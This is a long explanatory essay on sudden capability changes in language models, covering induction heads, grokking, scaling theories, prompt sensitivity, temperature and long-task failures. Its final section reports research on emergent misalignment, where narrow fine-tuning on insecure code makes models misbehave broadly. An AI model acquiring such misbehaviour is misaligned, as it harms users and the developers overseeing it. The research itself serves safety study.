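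The best-known sudden change inside language models is the formation of induction heads, which continue sequences that occurred earlier in the text. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again. An attention head in an early layer adds information about the previous token to each position, so the position of "Dursley" also contains the information that "Mrs" came before it. In a later layer, the induction head uses this information to attend from the second "Mrs" to "Dursley" and makes "Dursley" more probable as the next token. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

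Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 models through training. Their broad measure of in-context learning was how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed level. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, which covers 1 or 2% of a large model's training. The change left a visible bump in the overall training loss. None of these measures has a cut-off, so all-or-nothing scoring can't have produced the jump.

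Some predictions got worse. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing a repeated "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because they now predicted "Dursley" after "Mrs".

Matching dates don't prove that induction heads caused the improvement. The network might have learned at that moment to combine its layers in general, which would help with many things at once. So Olsson's team intervened. One-layer models can't normally form induction heads, because the procedure needs two heads in sequence, and these models showed no jump. The team then changed the design so that each head could blend a token's key (the label by which a head finds it) with the key of the token before:

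new keyⱼ = s · keyⱼ + (1 − s) · keyⱼ₋₁,

where training sets s between 0 and 1. This does the early head's job, so one layer is enough. One-layer models now showed the jump, and deeper models showed it sooner. In small models built only from attention layers, disabling the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

Olsson and colleagues had no such knock-out tests for their full-scale models, so their evidence there is correlational. For some large models, they also had only 15 snapshots of training. The gain was about the same in models of very different sizes, so induction heads alone don't explain why solved examples helped the largest GPT-3 model with addition much more than the small ones.

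### Grammar in BERT

In BERT, a model that fills in hidden words from the context on both sides, some attention heads come to link words that belong together grammatically, such as a verb and its object. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained the 12-layer version with three seeds and measured how accurately one could read a sentence's grammatical links from the model's attention heads. This accuracy rose sharply at the start of a steep fall in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Scores on BLiMP, a test of which of two sentences is grammatical, also changed abruptly shortly afterwards. These abrupt changes remained when the team switched to continuous metrics.

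To find out whether the grammar scores depended on the attention structure, they added a term to the training loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ · (attention between grammatically linked words).

A positive λ discourages the structure and a negative one encourages it. These are the results after 100,000 steps:

| Attention to linked words | Prediction loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
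| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

When Chen and colleagues discouraged the structure throughout, neither break clearly appeared. They conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar, which is a little strong. The model still scored 67%, well above the 50% expected from guessing, and the penalty also worsened prediction in general, so it may have harmed grammar indirectly. Encouraging the structure didn't improve grammar, and its strength didn't correlate with ability across seeds. There is better evidence that the internal change came before the visible one, and that blocking the first also blocked the second.

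The timing of an intervention mattered too. Models turned out worst when the team lifted the penalty at around 6,000 steps, while a competing strategy was forming. Adjusting the training settings during a sudden change may therefore do lasting harm.

### A jump with a gradual cause

Conversely, a visible jump can follow slow internal progress. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time and then suddenly starts getting them right. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied this in a one-layer network that adds two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around 10,000 passes through the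 training data, then rose to nearly 100%.

The team worked out how the finished network calculates. It treats each number as a rotation, like the hand of a clock with 113 marks. To add 100 and 50, it turns the hand by 100 marks and then by 50, which takes it once round and on to 37, the right remainder. It runs five such clocks at different speeds. For each possible answer c to a + b, it adds up

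cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The right answer makes every cosine equal to 1, for a total of 5 if the clocks have equal weight. An answer that is off by 8 still gets 0.998 from the clock with k = 14, but the five together give it only 1.4.

Knowing the five speeds, the team could go back to earlier checkpoints and track the clock mechanism. One measure, restricted loss, keeps only the part of the output that the five clocks produce. Another, excluded loss, removes that part and shows how well the network can still answer the training pairs from memory. They divide training into three phases:

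| Passes through the data | Inside the network | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training pairs | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The clocks gradually take over from memory | Still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade away | Falls suddenly |

Weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the parameters, drives the last two phases, because the clocks work with smaller parameters than a memorised table needs. Without weight decay or a similar rule, the network didn't grok.

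The loss on new pairs is a continuous score, and it fell suddenly even though the mechanism had been growing for 8,000 passes. A jump in a continuous score therefore rules out a scoring artefact but doesn't prove that anything formed suddenly inside the network. This weakens one reply to Schaeffer's team, namely that such jumps are a sign of an abrupt change in the model.

The method is poorly suited to early warning because Nanda and colleagues could choose what to track only after reverse-engineering the trained network, and they could not predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers typically derive progress measures retrospectively. It also describes a theory by Varma and others, who explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. They used the theory to predict two new behaviours, which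 they then observed. Some networks lose the general solution after reaching it, and others reach it only partly.

### How many steps add up to a smooth curve

Induction heads affect so much text that their formation shows in the overall loss, but most skills are needed far less often. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that models learn everything in discrete units, or quanta, each of which is either learned or not. Models learn the most frequently useful units first, and the k-th unit is useful for a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1). If learning a unit lowers the loss by a fixed amount on the tokens that need it, then after n units the remaining avoidable loss is roughly proportional to n^−α, which is a power law, the form that scaling laws take.

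For example, suppose α = 1, so that skill k is needed for about 0.61/k² of all tokens. Each token needs one skill, and its loss is 3 before the model learns that skill and 1 afterwards. A model that has learned only skill 1 has an average loss of 1 + 2 × (1 − 0.61) = 1.78.

| Skills learned | Loss on tokens that need skill 10 | Loss on all tokens | Amount above the minimum of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
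| 1 | 3 | 1.78 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.48 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.27 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.14 | 0.14 |
| 16 | 1 | 1.07 | 0.07 |
| 32 | 1 | 1.04 | 0.04 |

The loss on tokens that depend on skill 10 drops in a single step when the model learns that skill. Those tokens make up only 0.6% of the text, so the step lowers the overall loss by just 0.012, which is hard to see among the contributions of other skills. Doubling the number of learned skills roughly halves the avoidable loss, and so does doubling the model's size if every skill takes up the same number of parameters. Scores on a benchmark will jump if it depends on one skill or on several that are close together in the order of learning, and will climb steadily if its skills are spread out.

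Michaud and colleagues confirmed that real networks can behave this way. They trained small networks on a mixture of 500 artificial tasks, some much more frequent than others. The networks learned each task abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, but the average loss fell smoothly.

The results for language are less clear. The team tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary). For some tokens the loss dropped at one size, but for most it dropped at several. Either most tokens draw on many skills, or the steps don't exist. The team concedes that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation, and that with one run per size, some sharp drops could be noise. They also tried to measure how often models use each skill, and got an exponent of −1.24 where the theory predicts −1.08.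 The uncertainty is at least 0.2, so this agreement is only weak evidence for the theory.

More recent work supports the idea of hidden steps but questions whether frequency alone sets their order. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a study by Kangaslahti and others, who split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had concealed. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the gain from extra parameters well but usually underestimates the gain from extra training steps. The paper's own "domino" model, in which finishing one skill starts the next, seems to match published scaling laws better. If frequencies fall exactly as 1/k, both models wrongly predict no gain from size.

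### Why small models miss rare skills

In the quantization model, a small network simply runs out of room. This raises the question of why it can't fit in a rare skill if it trains for long enough. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, answer it by training networks of different widths on a mixture of 32 simple tasks, each with its own set of features. They prove that the best solution for a network with room for N features keeps the N most valuable ones, where

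value = frequency of the task × how much of the task the feature explains.

Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and each task's features have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. Multiplied by the task's share of the data, these strengths become 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04 for the common task, and 0.05 for the rare task's strongest feature. A network with room for only four features uses them all for the common task, however long it trains. A network with room for five starts to learn the rare task. The smaller network could still learn the rare task if it trained on nothing else, which may be why brief fine-tuning can give a small model an ability that pretraining didn't.

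The team also withheld a rare task for 1,280 steps at a time and then showed it in a single batch. Narrow networks learned a little from each of these batches but lost it before the next one, because updates for the common tasks overwrote it. Wide networks kept most of what they learned and built on it.

They then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with invented tasks. Only the larger ones learned the tasks that were both rare and complex, and updates for different tasks interfered less in those models. This is good evidence that size adds abilities in real language models. The claim that no amount of extra data would have helped the small ones is based on the simplified tasks and on extrapolated scaling laws. The theory is better at explaining why a model lacks an ability than why an ability would appear suddenly, since the larger network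 learns a rare task one feature at a time.

### When scattered facts join up

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for the jump itself. They call an ability emergent only if three conditions are met: performance on a task improves non-linearly, several tasks improve this way at once, and the model learns at that moment some structure in the data that the tasks depend on. This definition resembles the strict one of Krakauer and colleagues but is easier to test.

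Their test case is an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which properties go with which things, such as that a man can walk but a telephone can't. They trained transformers on a stream of sentences that almost never repeated, so the models could not rely on memorising the training set, which is central to the explanation of grokking. When a model had learned the grammar and the rules, its scores on several narrower tasks began to rise suddenly.

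In the theory, this resembles percolation, in which isolated patches merge as connections accumulate. Each thing and each property is a dot, and a line joins each pair that appear together in the training data. At first the lines form small clusters. Past a critical number of lines, most of these clusters merge into one, and the model can then infer that a thing and a property belong together from the chain of lines between them.

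When lines are drawn at random between E things and K properties, the large cluster appears at about √(E × K) lines. With 1,000 of each, that is 1,000 lines out of a million possible pairs. At 500 lines, the largest cluster contains a tiny share of the dots, and at 2,000 it contains about 80%. Doubling the number of things and properties quadruples the possible pairs but only doubles the number of lines needed for the large cluster to appear. Lubana and colleagues report that the jump in their networks moved as the theory predicted when they changed the structure of the data.

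Developers would most like to be able to forecast from the data alone when a jump will come, but Lubana's team could do this only because they had written the language and knew its structure completely. Nobody has such a description of web text, and the team say only that a predictive theory is possible "at times".

They also object to token edit distance, the smooth score that Schaeffer's team used for arithmetic. If the right answer is 21, the answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit and score the same, although 22 is much closer. So a score can rise smoothly without measuring progress towards the skill. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that a better score would rise suddenly.

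### Stable order, random timing

If skills build on one another, different models should learn them in a similar order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested this on ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as putting a word into capitals or turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". For each model, they ranked the tasks by the first checkpoint at which accuracy passed 80%.

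The rankings agreed well, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 across the 45 pairs of models (range 0.64 to 0.93), even though the families had trained on different data. Copying came first and multi-step problems came late. In 54 of 76 comparisons, the composite task appeared no earlier than its parts. In 19 it appeared before one of them, and in 3 it appeared before both.

Models usually learned the parts of a task first, but in more than a quarter of cases a model passed the composite test before a test for one of the parts. A task that looks like a building block to a person may not be one for the model, or the prompt for the simple task may have been harder to follow. The correlations between models also dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues dated each task by when a model reached a fraction of its own best score, rather than a fixed accuracy.

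They could also predict the learning curve of a composite task without testing the model on it during training. They compared the task's internal representation with those of other tasks and assumed that tasks with similar representations have similar learning curves. The predictions accounted for 68 to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. But the representation comes from prompts that the model answered correctly, so the method can't be used to predict an ability that no checkpoint has yet shown.

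The order can be stable even though runs that differ only in seed learn a skill at different times. Baherwani and colleagues trace that randomness to attention. They took the first checkpoint that could solve a prompt and the one just before it, which couldn't, and imposed the later model's attention patterns on the earlier model, leaving everything else unchanged. Doing this for up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement, which means the earlier model already had most of what it needed apart from the right attention patterns.

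The result is persuasive but has two weaknesses. On a copying task, a pattern borrowed from a successful model indicates which token to copy, so it provides much of the answer. Neighbouring checkpoints are also 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, which is nearly as long as the whole window in which induction heads form. The jump could look gradual with more frequent checkpoints.

An artificial task shows why attention heads might make little progress for a long time and then improve suddenly. The network receives 16 random bits and must determine, for each output, whether an odd number of three particular bits are 1. There are 560 possible triples, and looking at two of the right three bits gives no information about the answer, so finding some of the right bits does little to reduce the loss. The loss stayed flat and then fell in steps, as heads settled on the right bits for one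 output after another. Steering the heads towards the right bits from the start removed the flat stretches. The task was hardest when each output depended on about half the bits, which is also when the number of possible combinations is largest.

Learning here resembles a search, and the random starting parameters affect how soon a head finds the pattern. A larger model has more heads searching in parallel, and adding heads helped more than making each head bigger. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, compares heads to lottery tickets. It also notes that Pythia models of the same size ended with similar training losses but different skills. A narrow ability could therefore appear in one run and not in another without a developer being able to tell from the pretraining loss.

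### From small networks to large ones

The experiments that altered a network's internals and observed the result all used small models: one-layer transformers, small attention-only models, BERT and Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. For models with billions of parameters, these studies provide correlations, learning curves and the OLMo experiment with invented tasks. None links a jump from the 2022 list, such as GPT-3's on addition, to a circuit that formed at the model size where the jump appeared. It is reasonable to expect sudden internal changes in large models, since induction heads formed at about the same point in training across very different model sizes, but nobody has shown that such changes caused the jumps on the 2022 list.

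A frontier developer has full access to its own models and could look for a sudden change inside them, but it would need to save checkpoints often. Liu's team worked with checkpoints roughly 20 billion tokens apart, and a change that takes 2.5 billion tokens, as the formation of induction heads does, would usually fall between two of them. The developer would also need to know what to measure. Researchers could design tests for induction heads because they had already worked out the mechanism in small models, but no one has worked out the mechanism behind an ability such as finding flaws in software.

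## Testing a finished model for abrupt responses

A language model whose parameters no longer change can still behave very differently after a small change in how someone uses it. Rewording a question, raising a sampling setting slightly or doubling the length of a task can turn mostly right answers into mostly wrong ones. A change in behaviour that is out of proportion to its cause is a non-linear response. It is easier to study than a jump between model sizes because a tester can try dozens of settings without training anything. The tester still has to find out whether the model's behaviour changed abruptly or only its score did.

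### One design for every factor

The tester varies one factor, such as task length, and holds everything else fixed, including the questions and the exact model version. If the factor can grow many times over, the settings should rise by a constant ratio (such as 10, 14, 20 and 28 steps). The tester first runs a coarse sweep to find the range where the score changes fastest, then tests that range again in finer steps and with new questions, because the steepest part of a noisy curve is usually steep partly by chance.

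Each setting needs many repeats. When the success rate is near 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points with 10 attempts and 5 with 100.

The plot should show each question's success rate as well as the average. The average can slope gently even when the success rate on each question changes abruptly, because the changes happen at different points. A user who relies on one kind of question will still see a sudden failure.

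Finally, the tester works out how steep the curve would be if the model changed steadily. If each step in the factor raised the log-odds of a right answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1, the success rate over seven settings could go 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95%. The middle steps add 23 points each and the outer ones only 7, although the log-odds rise equally at every step. The model has changed abruptly only if the measured curve is clearly steeper than this, or if a continuous measure such as the log-odds also jumps.

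### Prompt wording and format

Prompt formats have no natural order, so a tester has to sample them instead of stepping through them. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote a grammar that generates formats with the same meaning but different details, such as capitalization, the punctuation after a label, and whether the options have letters or Roman numerals. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten formats at random, kept the solved examples the same, and measured the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats.

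The median spread across formats was 7.5 points, and on one task with the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 it was 76. The effect persisted with bigger models, more solved examples and instruction tuning. Format could also change which model looked better. When one of the two larger LLaMA-2 models beat the other by at least two points, switching to another format put the other model ahead by at least two points 14% of the time. In most of those reversals, both results were statistically significant.

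Even if format has no effect, the best and worst of ten scores will differ by chance. If the true accuracy is 70% and each format is tested on a separate set of 1,000 questions, the average spread would be about 4.5 points. Sclar and colleagues reused the same questions across formats, which removes much of this noise, and their 76-point spread is far larger than chance could produce.

Scoring explains some of the sensitivity. The spreads were even larger when the team required the output to begin with the right answer, partly because some formats led a model to give no valid option. Their main results avoid this problem by ranking the listed options, but a ranked answer still changes abruptly when one option overtakes another. Suppose a new format raises the log probability of one option by 0.3 on every question. The answer changes only where that option was less than 0.3 behind the top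 one. A model with small gaps between its options on most questions could change most of its answers at once, while a model with large gaps would change almost none. Format does shift the model's probabilities, but scoring can turn a small shift into a large change in its answers.

Those models are now several generations old. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 recent ones for Google on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, and according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has one original and three variants with different wording, objects or layout. The five best models got 96 to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently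 across repeated tries and variants. The leader, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

Simple arithmetic could explain most of that drop. A model with a 97% chance of getting each answer right will get all four right 89% of the time (0.97⁴), even if rewording the question has no effect. Requiring more than four correct answers would lower the figure further. The consistency score is useful to someone who needs a model to be right every time, but it doesn't by itself show that models respond abruptly to small changes in a question.

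The questions also aren't a fair sample of easy ones, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did on text. To find out whether wording causes the errors, a tester can run each variant many times and compare the results. If a model gets one variant right 20 times out of 20 and another only twice, the difference between the variants matters. If it gets 11 out of 20 on both, it is unreliable on that kind of question.

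### Sampling temperature

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, zᵢ. The program that picks the next token turns these scores into probabilities with

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature. At T = 1 the probabilities are the ones the model learned. A lower temperature favours the likeliest tokens, and a higher one brings all the probabilities closer together. Small models tend to repeat themselves at low temperatures and write gibberish at high ones.

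Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, looked for a temperature at which a model's text changes sharply. They used the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to generate 10,000 texts at each temperature and text length, and replaced every word with its part of speech. They then measured how strongly proper nouns at one point in a text were correlated with proper nouns further on, and summed the correlations over all distances. Below a temperature of about 1, the sum kept growing in proportion to the length of the text, which means that even distant parts remained correlated. Above 1, the sum levelled off. At the boundary, the correlation decayed slowly with distance, as a power law, much as it does in text written by people.

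The result held for Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, for small models in five other languages, and when the team recorded only where the spaces fell. None of these measures has a pass mark, so scoring can't have created the boundary. Strictly, though, a phase transition is defined in the limit of infinitely long texts, and in texts of a fixed length the change spreads over a range of temperatures. Nakaishi and colleagues also note that some modern models rarely repeat themselves even well below the boundary.

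Other studies put the boundary elsewhere. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) compares the full output distribution at neighbouring temperatures and finds the largest changes near 0.02 and 0.5. It suggests calling the change at 0.5 a crossover, because the same change appears in a trivial model that picks words by overall frequency and ignores context. According to *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026), Bahamondes found a transition in GPT-2 at about 0.1. The same paper reports power-law correlations without an apparent critical temperature in an artificial language, so a power law alone is weak evidence of a transition. These studies measured different things, and none of their figures is a safe limit that users can simply adopt.

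In *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025), Qwen2.5 models of different sizes all turned from meaningful text to nonsense at the same temperature. That may sound like a deep property of the models, but the sampling formula can produce a steep collapse without any help. Take an invented model with one sensible token at every step, whose score is 15 higher than that of each of 50,000 senseless ones:

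| Temperature | Chance of the sensible token | Chance of 100 sensible tokens in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 99.96% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 99.7% | 75% |
| 1.0 | 98.5% | 22% |
| 1.1 | 94% | 0.3% |
| 1.2 | 84% | Practically 0 |

As the temperature rises, the scores stay the same and the chance of a sensible token falls smoothly. But the pass rate on a test that fails any text containing a senseless token would collapse between temperatures of 0.9 and 1.1. For shorter texts, it would collapse at a higher temperature. A tester should sweep the temperature on the actual task, at its usual length, and record the rates of repetition and nonsense as well as the pass rate. Many applications also cut off unlikely tokens before sampling, which would prevent the collapse in this example. Nakaishi's team deliberately avoided such a cut-off.

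### The number of skills on offer

AI agents often choose from a list of tools or "skills", each with a short description and instructions. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could pick the right skill for each task from lists of 5 to 200. Accuracy stayed above 90% with up to 20 skills, began to fall at about 30 skills, and was near 20% with 200.

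Li calls this a phase transition, with accuracy stable up to a critical size and then falling sharply. The numbers don't support that description. Li fitted the curve

accuracy = α / (1 + (S/κ)^γ),

where S is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with few skills and κ is the number at which accuracy halves. The exponent γ, which sets the steepness, came out at 1.72 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.56 for GPT-4o. With those values, the list has to grow 13-fold to 17-fold for accuracy to fall from 90% of its maximum to 10%. The curve fits well, but Li didn't compare it with one that has a real break.

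The way Li built the lists may explain most of the decline. All the skills came from a pool of 200, made up of 40 categories with five similar skills in each. A short list drawn at random contains few skills from the same category, while the full list contains all five from every category. Imagine a selector that always finds the right category and then guesses among the skills in it. Its expected accuracy is the number of categories on the list divided by the number of skills:

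| Skills on the list | Fitted accuracy, GPT-4o-mini | Right category, then a guess |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 83% |
| 50 | 72% | 61% |
| 100 | 45% | 39% |
| 200 | 20% | 20% |

The two columns have nearly the same shape. Li wrote each task to fit only one skill, but the models may not have been able to distinguish similar descriptions.

Li's second experiment supports the same conclusion. With 20 clearly different skills, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were both right every time. When the list held ten skills and a look-alike for each, such as "compute average" next to "calculate sum", accuracy fell by 18 to 30%, although the list still had 20 skills. With two look-alikes for each of ten skills, GPT-4o scored 70% and GPT-4o-mini 37%. Making the instructions for each skill ten times longer had no clear effect.

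When the models chose a group first and then a skill within it, GPT-4o-mini's score on long lists rose from about 45% to about 84%, and GPT-4o's rose from 63% to 72%. However, the look-alike skills in that test were near-synonyms. A model that picked "Compute Total" when the expected answer was "Calculate Sum" got no credit, though a user would hardly notice the difference.

The decline is thus gradual, and comes partly from the models' trouble telling similar descriptions apart and partly from strict marking. Anyone testing a newer agent should lengthen the list once with unrelated skills and once with similar ones, and give credit for any skill that would do the job. The limit of 20 or 30 skills applies to Li's lists and to two models from 2024.

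### Small errors over many steps

A task with many steps works like exact match on a long answer. If errors are independent and the model never corrects them, its chance of completing t steps is pᵗ, where p is its accuracy per step. On a task of 500 steps, raising p from 99% to 99.9% lifts the success rate from under 1% to about 61%:

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | Length with 50% success |
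|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% | Practically 0 | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% | 14% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% | 6,931 steps |

The last column comes from a formula in Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The length at which a model succeeds with probability s is

H = ln s / ln p.

When errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can handle. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.5% and then to 0.25% improves accuracy less the second time, but doubles the manageable length both times.

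The formula can also test whether a model makes more errors per step on longer tasks. If the error rate per step is constant, success falls from 90% to 10% as the task becomes about 22 times longer, whatever that rate is, because ln 0.1 / ln 0.9 ≈ 22. If measured success falls from 90% to 10% over a much smaller increase in length, accuracy per step must be getting worse as the task gets longer.

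Sinha and colleagues checked this with a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Even so, the best model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. With constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

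To find out why, the team rewrote the record of earlier turns. Even with a fully correct record, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of a conversation lowers accuracy by itself. Models with over 200 billion parameters largely avoided this. But the models, including the largest, made more mistakes as the team put more wrong totals into the record. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It is a real feedback effect in the model, since one error makes the next more likely.

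Self-conditioning can't explain the short runs, though. The team counts a run as over at the first mistake, so any harm from having mistakes in the record comes too late to affect the run's length. Self-conditioning matters more for tasks that can still succeed after a few errors, where one mistake may lead to many more. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Deleting old turns from the record also helped.

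Sinha and colleagues had models add up many numbers in a single turn and looked for the largest number of steps each could complete with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, couldn't handle more than six. Among reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Under the formula, an 80% chance of finishing 120 steps requires 99.81% accuracy per step, and an 80% chance of finishing 2,176 requires 99.99%. So an 18-fold difference in length could come from a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points in accuracy per step. Taking a vote among several attempts barely increased the number of steps models could complete.

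Real tasks fit the formula less well because some steps are much harder than others, and an agent that notices a mistake can often undo it. A success curve on long tasks is steep mostly because success requires getting everything right. Only the steepness that remains after a tester accounts for step-by-step accuracy comes from the model.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known claim that models fail abruptly on harder tasks comes from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle whose size could be adjusted. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The team ran 25 attempts per puzzle size and checked every move with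 a simulator. Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew, then collapsed to almost zero at a size that varied between models.

Some of that collapse comes from plotting results against the number of disks. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so adding only four or five disks makes the solution 22 times longer. A model with a constant 99.5% accuracy per move would solve 86% of puzzles with 5 disks, 53% with 7, 28% with 8 and under 1% with 10, which would look like a sudden failure on such a plot.

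The actual fall was steeper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 disks, which need 31 moves. With 8 disks, which need 255, almost none of the solutions it tried in its reasoning were right. If its success rate with 5 disks was 95% and its accuracy per move had stayed the same, it should have solved about 66% of the 8-disk puzzles. It could also make its first error earlier on a larger puzzle, before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10.

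The length of the models' reasoning is another sign that the models themselves behaved differently. Their reasoning grew longer as the puzzles got harder, then shorter near the point of collapse, although they were mostly well below their output limits. Shojaee and colleagues take this as evidence of a basic limit on such models' ability to reason.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, blames the experiment. Its main objections are these:

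- Long solutions run into the limit on output. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks take some 41,000 tokens and 13 take 82,000, more than the 64,000 available. One model was seen to break off with the remark that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.
- In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With the three-person boat that Apple used, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so the models failed at something impossible.
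- When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always got it right.

The second objection is correct, but it can't account for all of the River Crossing failures, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. The first objection doesn't explain most of the Hanoi results. A solution for 8 disks needs only about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the token limit. He argues instead that the models chose to stop early. If so, they may have been able to continue, but their behaviour still changed abruptly. The third objection is based on few trials, and those trials tested a different ability. The program for Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise, so a model can recall it without being able to carry out hundreds of moves.

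Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep each answer short, they asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time and started each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks. The length of a single answer therefore can't fully explain the failures, but accumulated errors still could, because the model had to make 255 correct moves in all. Ten attempts per size are also too few to locate the drop precisely.

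On solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini did well even with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work. Size and difficulty are therefore different factors, and changing a puzzle's size may or may not change its difficulty.

Shojaee and colleagues also put the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The team interpreted this as a further weakness in reasoning. Sinha and colleagues reply that the models evidently know the plan, since they follow it correctly for many moves, but fail to carry it out fully. This is the better explanation for the Tower of Hanoi, and it also fits the failures when the prompt included the method. It fits River Crossing less well, because a model that goes wrong within 11 moves has had little time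 to accumulate errors. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of that puzzle in training.

The collapse thus came partly from the scoring, which required a perfect sequence of moves whose length doubled with each disk, and partly from the models, which became less accurate per move and wrote less. Neither explains the failures on the impossible River Crossing puzzles, which a solver program would have caught before the test began. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed are weak evidence about current models.

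### Narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning produces a new version of a model, but the same design still works if the factor being varied is the amount of fine-tuning data. Safety researchers worry most about emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. A developer whose data may contain bad examples needs to know whether the damage grows gradually with the number of them or appears only above a certain number.

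*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 study of how this misbehaviour develops during training. The study used rank-1 LoRA, a method that leaves a layer's original parameters W alone and learns only a small addition,

W + b·aᵀ,

where a and b are two lists of numbers. Whatever the layer learns can change its output only along the single direction b, so researchers can follow that direction from one training step to the next. Across several model families and sizes, the models learned the directions for misbehaviour within a narrow window of training steps. Since the change shows up in the parameters, which have no pass mark, at least part of the abruptness is in the model.

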